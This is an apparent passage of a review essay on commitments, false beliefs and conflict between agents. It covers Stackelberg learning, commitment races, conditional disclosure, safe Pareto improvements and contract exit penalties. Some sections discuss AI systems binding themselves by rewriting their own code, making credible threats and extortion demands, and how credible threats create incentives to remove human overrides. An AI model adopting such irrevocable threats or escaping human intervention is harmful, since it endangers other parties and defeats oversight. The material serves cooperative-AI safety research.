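Holding firm protects the leader from a bluff, but the leader loses a lot if it mistakes a strict follower for an ordinary one. If it is 90% sure that the follower is ordinary but the follower is actually strict, the leader gets 0.5 a round instead of 2.1. This loss of 1.6 is four times what it would have lost to an ordinary follower's lie.

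For security games, Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy, and a rougher method for cases where the attacker's payoffs could be anything. In their tests, the defender did significantly better with either method than by ignoring the manipulation. The problem is harder in other leader-follower games. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* reports that the best countermeasure is NP-hard even to approximate, so no known method can do this quickly in every large game. Birmpas and colleagues also expect the problem to be very challenging when a follower can pretend to have any payoffs.

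### When the leader doesn't know what kinds of follower exist

To offer a menu, a leader needs a list of the follower's possible types. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) considers a leader without such a list. The leader meets a follower of a randomly chosen type each round, and doesn't know how common each type is or what any type wants. Each follower picks whatever is best for it in the current round and doesn't lie.

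Bollini and colleagues measure the leader's performance by its regret, which is how much less it earns over T rounds than it would have earned with the best fixed commitment:

R<sub>T</sub> = T × (payoff per round of the best commitment) − (expected total payoff)

A leader that gets 2.1 a round when it could have had 2.5 has a regret of 40 after 100 rounds. Learning succeeds if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because the average loss per round then falls towards zero.

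The leader's regret depends heavily on what it can see after each round. If it sees only the follower's action, then for any learning method there is a game with few actions and types in which regret is on the order of 2<sup>2L</sup>, where L is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff. For 32-bit payoffs, 2<sup>2L</sup> is 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion.

The proof uses a game in which the leader earns something only if every type picks one particular action, and all the types do so only within a tiny region of possible commitments. Everywhere else the leader sees the same replies, so it learns nothing from a failed attempt about where to look next. It may have to try an enormous number of regions one after another.

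If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, it can avoid this blind search. It works out separately which commitments lead each type to pick which action, then looks for where those regions overlap. In each stage, the algorithm estimates how common the types are, maps the replies of the common ones, discards commitments that are clearly too poor, and halves the loss it will tolerate in the next stage. Its regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds. If T rises from 10,000 to a million, this part of the regret grows only tenfold, so the average loss per round falls to a tenth.

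No method can make regret grow more slowly than √T, even if the leader knows every type's payoffs from the start. Regret also grows exponentially with the number of actions the leader has, which earlier work showed is unavoidable. So the guarantee is useful mainly to a leader with few actions.

The requirement to see types may be the harder one to meet. If the leader relies on followers to report their own types, ordinary followers can again claim to be strict. The information would have to come from a source the follower can't easily fake, such as an independent record of what it does elsewhere. The result for leaders that see only actions is a worst case, based on a game designed to be hard to learn. In the worked game, a leader could try a range of probabilities and see which earned the most.

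### When a false picture helps

One agent's manipulation can partly cancel another agent's error. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a leader that repeatedly estimates a number known only to the follower, who also knows how the leader learns. In one example, the leader's method is biased, and the follower's manipulation happens to push the estimate back towards the truth. The leader therefore has less regret than it would have had with an honest follower.

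A false belief can also help when there is no second error for it to offset. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025, revised 2026) proves that a leader with a wrong model of the follower can sometimes incur a smaller penalty than one with the right model. In the paper's first example, two agents try to keep a quantity close to zero. It starts at 7.6 and grows by 70% a step unless they push it down. Each agent is penalized for its own effort and for the quantity's distance from zero. The leader announces its pushes for all five steps, and the follower plans its own in reply. After three steps, the leader revises its plan and the follower responds again.

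One leader knows the follower's true costs. The other believes that effort costs the follower about half as much as it really does. Negative pushes move the quantity towards zero:

| | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first push | −4.60 | −2.28 |
| Follower's first push | −7.53 | −13.43 |
| Leader's last two pushes, as announced | 0.19, 0.12 | 0.52, 0.25 |
| Leader's last two pushes, as carried out | −1.06, −0.30 | −1.56, −0.41 |
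| Leader's cost, first three steps | 1,443.2 | 1,227.7 |
| Leader's cost after that | 50.7 | 162.9 |
| Leader's total cost | 1,493.9 | 1,390.6 |

The mistaken leader expects the follower to do most of the work, so it announces that it will push less at first and in the wrong direction later. The follower has to make up for both and pushes almost twice as hard at the start. When the leader revises its plan, it drops the push in the wrong direction, but the follower has already made the extra effort.

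A true belief guarantees the lowest cost only if the leader carries out its whole plan. Based on the published pushes, the cost would have been about 1,646 with the true belief and 1,918 with the false one if neither leader had revised its plan. But leaders in games like this have a reason to revise. Announcing later steps influences the follower's early moves, and once the follower has made them, the leader would rather do something other than what it announced. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. If the leader will abandon the best complete plan partway through, that plan's opening moves may not be the leader's best opening moves.

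So the leader gains here from a commitment that the follower believes but the leader doesn't keep. The leader's cost falls by about 103, while the follower's rises from about 2,000 to about 5,400. A follower that had seen the leader abandon such plans before would have little reason to push so hard.

In another example, the players respond at each step to the current state of the game, so the leader has no announced plan to abandon. A false belief still lowers the leader's cost from 347.2 to 299.4. With the true belief, the leader finds it worthwhile to help at every step, and the follower relies on that help. The mistaken leader is so sure of the follower's motivation that it does almost nothing, and the follower works harder. A leader with the true belief would also do better by withholding help throughout, but it would have to bind itself to do so, and the false belief has the same effect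 as that commitment.

False beliefs are still risky for a leader. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues also ran sets of 1,000 simulated encounters in which a leader tried to avoid colliding with a follower that was tracking it, avoiding it or indifferent to it. Wrong beliefs sometimes gave the lowest cost when the follower was tracking or avoiding the leader, but never when it was indifferent. On average, the leader's cost was closest to the lowest when its belief was true, and much higher when its belief was wrong. A leader that started out unsure and updated its belief from the follower's movements did nearly as well as the best.

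## When do threats based on false beliefs end in conflict?

Commitments can clash only when both agents can make them. If only the leader can commit and it has false beliefs about the follower, the follower may respond worse than the leader expected, but it has no commitment of its own to oppose the leader's.

Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide and get nothing unless they agree. A believes that B will accept 3, so it binds itself to demand 7. At the same moment, B binds itself to demand 6 because it believes that A will accept 4. The demands add up to 13, so both get nothing. Each was right that the other would rather take the smaller share than get nothing, but wrongly assumed that the other was still free to take it.

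A weaker commitment device would have served them better. Suppose each device holds with a certain probability, independently of the other. An agent whose device fails gives way to the other's demand, and if both fail they split the units equally:

| Chance that each device holds | A's average if B has not bound itself | A's average if both have | B's average if both have | Total if both have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
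| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 1.04 | 0.86 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A stronger commitment device increases A's gain if A is right that B is free to give way, but increases both agents' losses if B has bound itself. With a perfect device, A gains 2 units in the first case and loses the 4 units it could have accepted in the second. A should therefore use a perfect device only if the chance that B has bound itself is below one in three.

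The 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a similar case. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but neither can verify until later whether the other has done so. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other's is incompatible, but that would give the other a reason to make an incompatible demand.

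### Why rational parties fight

Fighting destroys things that the parties could have shared, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states go to war anyway. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) takes two answers from him. A party may have private information, such as its military strength, and a reason to misrepresent it. Or the parties may know everything relevant but be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement.

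To see the first, let A and B fight over the 10 units. The winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 1. B wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak:

| | B expects from fighting | A expects from fighting | Shares for B that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is strong | 6 | 2 | 6 to 8 |
| B is weak | 2 | 6 | 2 to 4 |

B knows whether it is strong or weak. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is strong, and makes a single offer, which B accepts if it is at least as good as fighting. Offering 6 always avoids a fight and leaves A with 4. Offering 2 leaves A with 8 if B is weak, but leads to a fight, worth 2 to A, if B is strong. A's average payoff from offering 2 is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, which is more than 4, so A offers 2 and a strong B fights. B could say that it is strong, but A would have no reason to believe it, because a weak B would say the same.

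Nobody made a mistake here. A's gamble was sensible because A believed the chance of a strong B was below two-thirds. A false belief can make the gamble a bad one. If 90% of the opponents A meets are strong but A still thinks only 30% are, it fights nine times in ten and averages 2.6, when it could have had 4 every time by not gambling.

To illustrate Fearon's second cause, suppose A knows that B is weak now but will be strong next year, when they are due to divide the units. A can expect to get 6 by fighting now. If it waits, B can demand up to 8. B would gladly promise to leave A with 7, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise, so A fights now. Hammond and colleagues mention a similar historical hypothesis, that German fear of Russia's growing power helped to cause the First World War and that a credible Russian commitment not to expand its influence might have prevented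 it.

A commitment device solves only the second problem. It can make the first more dangerous if an agent commits before finding out who it is dealing with.

### Committing before learning

Agents have a reason to commit early. In the division of 10 units, whichever agent commits first gets the larger share, provided that the other finds out in time. A gets 7 if it commits first and 4 if it commits second. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents can get caught in a race to commit as early as possible, when they know least about one another.

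His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how the present situation came about. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the victim to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it worries enough about its reputation. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

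Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems, A and B, that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. A counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution as bullying, while B counts any demand above the Nash solution. These are two standard definitions of a fair division. Nash's maximises the product of the parties' gains, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's makes the gains proportional to the most each party could hope for. If they are dividing 10 units and B has no use for more than 6, Nash's solution gives each 5, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives A 6.25 and B 3.75. A then demands 6.25 and B demands 5, which adds up to 11.25, so each sees the other as a bully. When they meet years later, they go to war even though neither is mistaken about the 10 units.

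Kokotajlo argues that agents clever enough to make such commitments might see the danger and still commit too early. All of them would gain if everyone waited and learned more, but each gains by moving while the others are still learning. To the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people today, he replies that a program can bind itself more drastically than a person, by altering its own code, and may have less reason to care about its reputation. Another objection is that an agent foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for other arguments of that form and be too incompetent to hurt anyone, which he hopes is true but wouldn't count on.

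*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, claimed that a superintelligent AI could escape a commitment race by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The more modest claim that remains is that the proposal could stop a slight overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

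None of this comes from experiments, and Kokotajlo himself was not certain that the problem is a big one.

### Disclosing on condition

If private information causes the fight, B could prove its strength by letting A's inspectors in. Economists have found that parties who can prove what they know often end up revealing everything, because others take silence as a bad sign. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of their paper, explains why this can fail.

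In an example adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, B has a weak point in one of two places. If A launches a surprise attack on the right place, A gains 1 and B loses 3. If A attacks the wrong place, A loses 2. A won't attack blindly, since it would lose 0.5 on average. But inspectors who measure B's strength will also find the weak point. If a strong B lets them in, A offers it 6 and then attacks, leaving it with 3. B does better to keep them out and fight, which gives it an expected 6.

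B needs a way to reveal its strength only to an opponent that has already given up the attack. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme, each agent submits a commitment device that can recognise the other's device. The agreed devices work like this:

1. Each agent learns its own private information and submits its device.
2. A device reveals its owner's information only if the other agent has submitted the agreed device.
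3. If both have, the devices carry out the outcome agreed for whatever the information turns out to be.
4. If the other agent has submitted anything else, the device tells it nothing and plays whatever holds that agent's payoff down the most.

Suppose the agreed outcome gives B 7 units if it is strong and 2 if it is weak, and rules out the attack. A averages 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5, up from 6.2. A strong B gets 7 instead of 6, and a weak B gets 2 as before. If A submits some other device, B refuses every offer, and A averages 4.8 from fighting. A weak B can't get 7 by posing as strong, because the scheme assumes that disclosures are verifiable.

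The theorem shows that such devices can support, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each agent, given what it knows about itself, at least the payoff the others could hold it down to. That includes outcomes in which nobody fights. Like Kalai and colleagues' theorem, this theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents will choose it.

The theorem assumes binding devices, disclosures that cannot be false and a source of randomness that everyone trusts. It also assumes a common prior, meaning that the agents start from the same probabilities for one another's private information.

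DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a version for programs that read each other's code, which doesn't require the programs to be identical. With a small probability, a program discloses and cooperates if it can do so without further checks. Otherwise it runs the other program to see whether that program would disclose and cooperate. The small probability keeps the programs from simulating each other forever, but it also lets a program gain slightly by cheating. If the probability is 1% and nobody can earn more than 10, that gain is at most about 0.2.

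An agent that shows another its code may reveal secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed box, where they can inspect one another and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. They acknowledged in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough for this.

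### What disclosure leaves in place

Two agents can reveal everything they know, and have inspectors confirm their honesty, yet still fight because they share a false belief. Suppose A and B can divide 10 peacefully or fight over it and lose 2 in the process. Both believe the winner will also capture a store worth 3, but the store is empty. They therefore expect fighting to leave them with 10 + 3 − 2 = 11 between them. No division of 10 can give both agents as much as they expect from fighting, so they fight and end up with 8 between them.

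Agents can also agree on every observation but disagree about what the observations imply. Suppose A and B have seen all of each other's forces, but each thinks it would win 70% of the time. Each then expects 6 from fighting, so again no division of the 10 units satisfies both. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the agents have no common prior.

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Jesse Clifton works through a threat that fails for this reason. One agent, the threatener, demands resources from another, the target, which isn't sure whether the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target loses 3 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. The target gives in if it believes the threatener is committed with probability above 0.3.

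The target actually puts the probability at 0.2, so it expects to lose only 2 on average by refusing. But the threatener thinks the target's figure is 0.5, so it expects the target to give in, commits itself and makes the threat. The target refuses, and the threatener has to carry out a threat that leaves both worse off. If both had used 0.2, and known it, the threatener would have seen that the threat was useless, and if both had used 0.5, the target would have given in. A shared figure therefore prevents the worst outcome whether or not it is accurate, though at 0.5 it does so by making extortion succeed.

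Agents built by different developers have no particular reason to have the same prior. Averaging their stated beliefs is an unreliable remedy because the target gains by understating its own. If the threatener honestly reports 0.5 and the target honestly reports 0.2, the average is 0.35 and the target would have to pay. If the target reports 0 instead, the average is 0.25 and it wouldn't have to pay. Clifton suggests that developers agree beforehand on how to score beliefs against the data both sides can see, and have their agents adopt the best-scoring belief when the stakes are high. The developers would still have to agree on the scoring rule.

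The same difficulty arises when agents have different ideas of fairness. In Clifton's repeated game of Chicken, taking turns would give one player an average of 1.75 and the other 0.5. To get equal payoffs, the players would have to reach one outcome twelve times for every seven times they reached the other. Either arrangement could be an equilibrium and seem fair. Two companies might each train agents that cooperate perfectly among themselves but clash with the other company's agents. Testing each company's agents separately would not reveal the problem.

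A commenter on the post objected that developers able to coordinate this closely could deploy a single shared agent, and that the real problem is that agents don't know who their partners are. Another commenter replied that agents may know a good deal about their partners and still fail to coordinate. It is also much easier for two rival companies to agree on a procedure for a few dangerous encounters than to build a joint system.

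### Improving the outcome without settling who is right

Agents that disagree about how a conflict would go also disagree about which settlements would improve on it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The answer depends on how they would play Chicken, which may be impossible to predict.

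A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that leaves every party at least as well off, and in some cases better off, however they would have played. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept. It grew out of an idea that Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. These are the payoffs to either player before and after the agreement:

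| | Before: other dares | Before: other swerves | After: other dares | After: other swerves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9 | 5 | −2 | 5 |
| Swerve | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In the original game, the second player can also concede, in which case the first player gets 8 and the second gets 0. The second player would never concede voluntarily, because swerving always gives it more. Under the agreement, the players choose "dare" or "swerve" only as labels, then carry out the actions agreed for that pair of labels. If either label is "swerve", the second player concedes and they divide the 8. If both labels are "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2.

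Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the agreement doesn't change when daring is the better choice. In both games, it is better if the chance that the other player dares is below one in six. A player who would have dared should therefore still dare. If both do so because each wrongly expects the other to swerve, the agreement doesn't correct their beliefs, but it reduces their losses from 9 each to 2.

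Making the crash less harmful would not be safe on its own. If the players changed the crash payoff from −9 to −2 and left everything else alone, daring would be the better choice whenever the other player's chance of daring was below 40%. In the equilibrium where both randomise, they would dare so much more often that each would average 2.2 instead of 2.67.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions. First, the players can make binding joint commitments before the game. Second, they never choose an option, such as conceding, that another option always beats, and they expect the same of each other. Third, they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* states the third assumption formally by requiring that there be some way of matching the two games' options under which the players' choices in one game correspond to their choices in the other. A learning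 agent could violate this assumption about behaviour, for instance by taking more risks when the sums are smaller.

The method also fails for the agents dividing 10 units. If one gives way, A and B get either 7 and 3 or 4 and 6. Both outcomes use up all 10 units, so no agreement between the agents can improve either outcome for one without hurting the other. A rescaling that leaves A's 7 and 4 and B's 3 and 6 unchanged can't change the zeros either.

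Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by bringing in an outsider. In the 10-unit case, A and B could sell an outsider the right to receive all 10 units if their demands clash. A buyer who puts the chance of a clash at 20% would pay up to 2. If A and B take 1 each, both are better off by exactly 1 in every outcome, including a clash, so their reasons for demanding more or less don't change. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, with such buyers, safe improvements exist in almost every game whose total payoff isn't fixed. However, the buyer would profit from a clash and might try to provoke one.

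Agents can also keep their demands and renegotiate if they clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs headed for a bad outcome switch to one that is better for both. Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version in which neither agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. If A demands 7 and B demands 6, A would get at least 4 and B at least 3.

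But agents may demand more if they expect a milder outcome when their demands conflict. If both raised their demands to 9, each would get only 1 by conceding, and the guarantee would also be worth only 1 to each. Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't encourage the others to raise their demands, but it has not settled how to define that condition.

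### Commitment ability as remedy and risk

These remedies all require agents that can bind themselves, but that ability also makes threats effective, so Hammond and colleagues call it "dual-use". An AI system could commit to erasing whatever another party shows it, which no person or organisation can reliably do. With that assurance, B might have let the inspectors in. But a ransomware gang that can credibly promise to restore its victims' files will collect more ransoms. Agents could also use commitments to shift their risks onto others, and in a large network a few commitments could set off many more.

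Besides the nuclear submarine's false alarm, Hammond and colleagues discuss two real automated weapons systems. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it would have left little chance to call the launch off. Even when people can override a system, they may not correct its mistake. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust it.

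Hammond and colleagues want to limit where AI systems may make commitments and what kinds they may make, and to keep people involved when the stakes are high. But some threats are credible only if nobody can intervene, so a government or company that wants others to believe its threat has a reason to remove the person who might notice a false alarm.

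## How can commitments allow for error and stay credible?

A promise, like an automated threat, becomes less credible if the agent can back out of it to correct a mistake. Suppose A and B add a clause to the joint investment contract that lets either of them leave if it comes to believe the project is unsound. The clause could save them from a bad project. But B can't see what A believes, and A gets 5 instead of 4 by leaving a sound project while B invests. A could claim to have lost confidence whenever leaving would give it a higher payoff, so B would have little reason to rely on the contract.

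### Commitment against flexibility

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this conflict within one person, who decides in advance which choices to leave open. The person will later learn something useful, such as how urgent their expenses are, but will also be tempted to overspend. They should remove every choice if temptation is the only concern, but keep them all if new information is.

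In the model, the person divides their money between spending now, c, and saving, k. In advance, they value a division at θU(c) + W(k), where U and W turn amounts of money into satisfaction and θ measures how urgent the spending is. When they choose, they value it at θU(c) + βW(k), where β is at most 1 and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend.

Suppose the person has 100, U and W are both natural logarithms, β is 0.5, and θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The amounts spent are then:

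| | Spending is not urgent (θ = 0.5) | Spending is urgent (θ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the person wants in advance | 33 | 60 |
| Free choice | 50 | 75 |
| Amount fixed in advance | 50 | 50 |
| Free choice up to 60 | 50 | 60 |

The cap of 60 is better on average than free choice or a fixed 50, by the standards the person holds in advance. Amador and colleagues call such a cap a minimum-savings rule and give conditions under which no other restriction does better. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrects two of Amador and colleagues' results, showing that the best contract can include "money burning", or giving up some money to nobody's benefit. This waste can be useful because a person with an urgent need is more willing to bear it.

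The cap works without anyone checking how urgent the spending is. If an outsider could verify the urgency, the person could commit to spending 33 or 60 as needed, and the conflict would disappear. Similarly, two agents can have someone check the reason for leaving a contract, or they can allow any reason but limit what an agent gains by leaving. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes governments that combine the two approaches. They can set any tariff below an agreed cap, but can exceed the cap only through a costly process of verifying the facts that justify a higher tariff.

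### Paying to leave

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts that either party can leave, for any reason, by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. The penalty must be above zero to bind anyone, but a very large one would bind both parties completely. With a moderate penalty, a party leaves only if it has a good enough reason to pay, so nobody has to verify the reason.

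In one of their examples, a buyer needs a job done and a supplier can do it, but each may later find a better partner. The buyer's best alternative will cost between 0 and 100, and the supplier's will pay between 0 and 110, with every amount in each range equally likely. No fully binding price suits both, because the supplier expects 55 from waiting and the buyer expects to pay only 50. But both gain from a contract at 52.5 that the buyer can leave by paying 30 and the supplier by paying 20. The buyer's average cost falls to about 45.8, and the supplier's average income rises to about 61.7.

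The supplier has to decide first, and it does better to stay unless its outside offer is above about 87. Any offer above 72.5 is worth more than the contract, even after the penalty of 20, but there is a 22.5% chance that the buyer will leave instead, which would free the supplier and earn it 30. This strategic waiting keeps some contracts in force that the parties would do better to end. Sandholm and Lesser prove that contracts with exit penalties can still benefit both sides more than fully binding ones.

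### An exit penalty for the joint investment

Suppose A and B sign the joint investment contract and then, before investing, both learn whether the project is sound. Each can leave by paying the other a penalty of d. In this version, an agent that stays must still invest, even if it has to do so alone. If both leave, their payments cancel out. A's payoffs are:

| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
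| Sound project, A stays | 4 | d − 2 |
| Sound project, A leaves | 5 − d | 0 |
| Unsound project, A stays | −6 | d − 2 |
| Unsound project, A leaves | 1 − d | 0 |

If the project is sound and B stays, A does better by staying when the penalty is above 1. If the project is unsound, A does better by leaving when the penalty is below 2, whatever B does. So with a penalty between 1 and 2, the agents can carry out sound projects together and will both leave unsound ones. If the true probability of a sound project is 0.3, the deal is now worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.2 to each agent, up from −3.

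Above 2, an agent that stays in an unsound project while the other leaves receives more than the 2 it loses by investing alone. Each then prefers to wait for the other to leave and pay, as in the game of Chicken. If both randomise, each leaves with probability (7 − d)/5 in equilibrium:

| Penalty | Chance that each agent leaves an unsound project | Each agent's average from an unsound project | True value of the deal to each agent |
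|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 100% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 80% | −0.4 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 60% | −1.2 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 40% | −2.4 | −0.48 |
| 6 | 20% | −4 | −1.6 |
| 7 or more | 0% | −6 | −3 |

A penalty of 5 therefore makes the deal worse than no deal, although either agent could still leave.

With a penalty between 1 and 2, A does better to leave even a sound project if it expects B to leave. If the penalty is 1.5, A should stay only if it thinks the probability that B will stay is above 0.5. If the penalty is 1.9, a probability above 0.1 is enough, so the penalty should be just below 2. Having one agent announce its decision first also helps. If A announces that it is staying in a sound project, B gets 4 by staying and less by leaving, so A can safely stay. Sandholm and Lesser favour such sequential decisions because they lead to only one equilibrium, whereas simultaneous decisions can lead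 to several.

In Sandholm and Lesser's own contracts, one party's exit also frees the other. In the joint investment, this would remove the temptation to leave a sound project, because the other agent would no longer invest alone. But any penalty above zero would then make each agent wait for the other to leave an unsound project, since the one that stayed would collect the penalty and lose nothing. The best penalty is therefore zero if neither agent has spent anything yet, but if one has already spent money it can't recover, letting the other leave for free would leave it unprotected.

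### When the news is missing or unclear

The whole gain from −3 to 1.2 depends on the agents learning something before they invest. Suppose they learn nothing and still believe the project is sound with probability 0.9. With a penalty of 1.9, A expects 3 from staying and 4.6 − 1.9 = 2.7 from leaving. Both agents therefore stay and lose 3 on average, as they would without the exit clause. A penalty below 1.6 would make each agent prefer to leave while the other invested, so the contract would no longer hold even for sound projects.

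Unclear news also makes the penalty hard to set. If a warning lowers both agents' belief to 0.8, each still values the deal at 2. But with a penalty of 1.9, A expects 2.3 from leaving while B invests, so the contract breaks down even though both consider the project worthwhile. The penalty would have to be 3.4 to keep both agents in until their belief falls to the break-even point of 0.6, and a penalty that high would make them wait for each other when they know a project is unsound.

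Overconfident agents also have little reason to ask for an exit. As calculated earlier, A and B would value learning the truth at only 0.6 instead of 4.2, so they might reject an exit clause that cost 1 each to draw up.

With an exit clause, agents can also be wrong about how likely the other side is to leave. In another of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a supplier turns down a customer who would pay 55 immediately and signs a contract at 60 instead. The buyer can leave by paying 10. The supplier believes that the buyer's alternatives will all cost at least 50, so it expects the buyer never to leave. In fact they range from 0 to 100, and the buyer leaves half the time. By then the other customer has gone, and the supplier averages only 35. When only one side's prospects are uncertain, as here, a false belief about them hurts only the agent that holds it. When both sides' prospects are uncertain,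 it can also hurt the other party, because it changes when the mistaken agent leaves.

Exit clauses can still reduce the work needed to correct a belief. Sandholm and Lesser point out that an agent can bid for many contracts using rough estimates, calculate carefully only for those it wins, and pay to leave any that turn out to be bad deals. If the contracts were fully binding, the agent would have to do all the careful calculation before bidding.

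### Clauses that depend on verified facts

A and B could instead agree to invest only if an inspector finds the project sound. If the inspector were perfect and free, the deal would also be worth 1.2 to each, and neither agent would have to wait for the other or pay to leave. Such a condition guards against false beliefs about the fact it names, but not against dangers that neither agent thought to include.

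Sandholm and Lesser give three reasons why such clauses are often impractical. The parties may not know what could happen. Even if they do, the number of combinations doubles with each event that may or may not happen, reaching 1,024 with ten events. And if only one party can observe an event, it may lie about it. Exit penalties avoid all three problems, because each agent decides for itself whether its reasons for leaving justify paying the penalty. But when the parties know the relevant events in advance and anyone can verify them, a clause is more efficient, because nobody stays in a bad contract hoping the other party will leave first and pay the penalty.

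### Short terms with renewal

Agents that repeat the same investment can agree to short terms and check their beliefs against the results before renewing. The optimists who lost an average of 150 each under a 50-round contract would have lost only 30 each with ten-round terms, because they would have had no reason to renew after the first. With 25-round terms, they would have lost 75 each before they could stop. Short terms require no outside inspector, but they correct only errors that show up in the results, and only after the agents have taken losses.

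The main drawback of short, renewable commitments is that they lack the protection of a long contract. Suppose B has to spend 5 in the first term on equipment that will earn the pair 8 in the second. Once B has paid, A can refuse to renew unless B shares the 8 equally. B would then get 4 and lose 1 overall, so it won't buy the equipment, although the pair would have gained 3. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Short terms could also prevent the turn-taking that Zhu and colleagues' agents learned, which depended on commitments covering several steps.

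### Asking before binding

Some mistakes are easier to correct before the agents commit. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2021) considers a provider that knows what it can promise but not what the recipient needs. The provider offers a short list of commitments, each with a deadline and a probability, and states how much it values each one. The recipient adds its own value for each and picks the commitment with the highest total.

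Suppose a chef can have food ready by step 3 with probability 0.6, or by step 6 with probability 0.9, and values these promises at 5 and 6. A waiter in a hurry might value them at 7 and 4, making the totals 12 and 10, so it picks the earlier deadline. A waiter with more time might value them at 4 and 8, making the totals 9 and 14, so it picks the later one. The chef doesn't need to know in advance whether the waiter is in a hurry.

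Choosing what to put on the list is difficult because the probability could be any number from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that the provider only needs to consider the probabilities at which the slope of its own value changes. A kitchen task based on the video game *Overcooked* had about five such probabilities for each deadline. The provider can then build the list one commitment at a time, adding whichever most improves the expected result.

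In the kitchen task, a score of 0 means no commitment and 100 means a central planner that sees everything. A random commitment scored 14.5. Asking the waiter one well-chosen question, with two options to choose from, scored 99.6, almost as good as full information. Offering five options raised the score only to 99.8.

But these agents shared a goal, and the recipient's true situation was always among those the provider considered possible. If their interests were opposed, the provider could overstate the value of the promise that suited it best. The method also can't correct an error that both agents share. If A asks B how likely the joint investment is to be sound, B will sincerely repeat their shared estimate of 0.9. A question helps more if it brings out facts that only one of them knows, such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

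An agent can also build some flexibility into the promise itself. A provider that makes one of the worst-case promises described earlier can still change its plan as it rules out possible environments.

### Contracts that act on reports

A program can enforce many of these designs. For example, a smart contract could hold A's and B's money and invest it when a data source reports that the project is sound. Neither agent could then back out dishonestly. But like the flood contract that depended on a water gauge, this one would act on a report even if the report was false.

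Let e be the share of unsound projects that the source reports as sound, and suppose it never rejects a sound one. The true value of the deal to each agent is then

0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × e × 6 = 1.2 − 4.2e

This value is 1.2 with no errors, falls to zero when the error rate e is about 29%, and returns to −3 if the source approves everything.

A digital signature can show who sent a report and that nobody altered it on the way, but an honest inspector with a broken instrument can sign a false reading. Using several sources reduces error if they fail independently. If three such sources are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but if all three rely on the same survey, the majority is wrong as often as the survey is. A deposit that a source loses for a false report can discourage lying, but only if the truth comes out later and the deposit is larger than the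 gain from the lie.

The contract also needs a rule for what happens if no report arrives. Sun and colleagues warn that an agent could disrupt the network so that a mediator never sees the other agents' messages. Anyone who profits from the investment has a reason to block a warning if the contract invests by default, and anyone who wants to leave has a reason to block an approval if it cancels by default.

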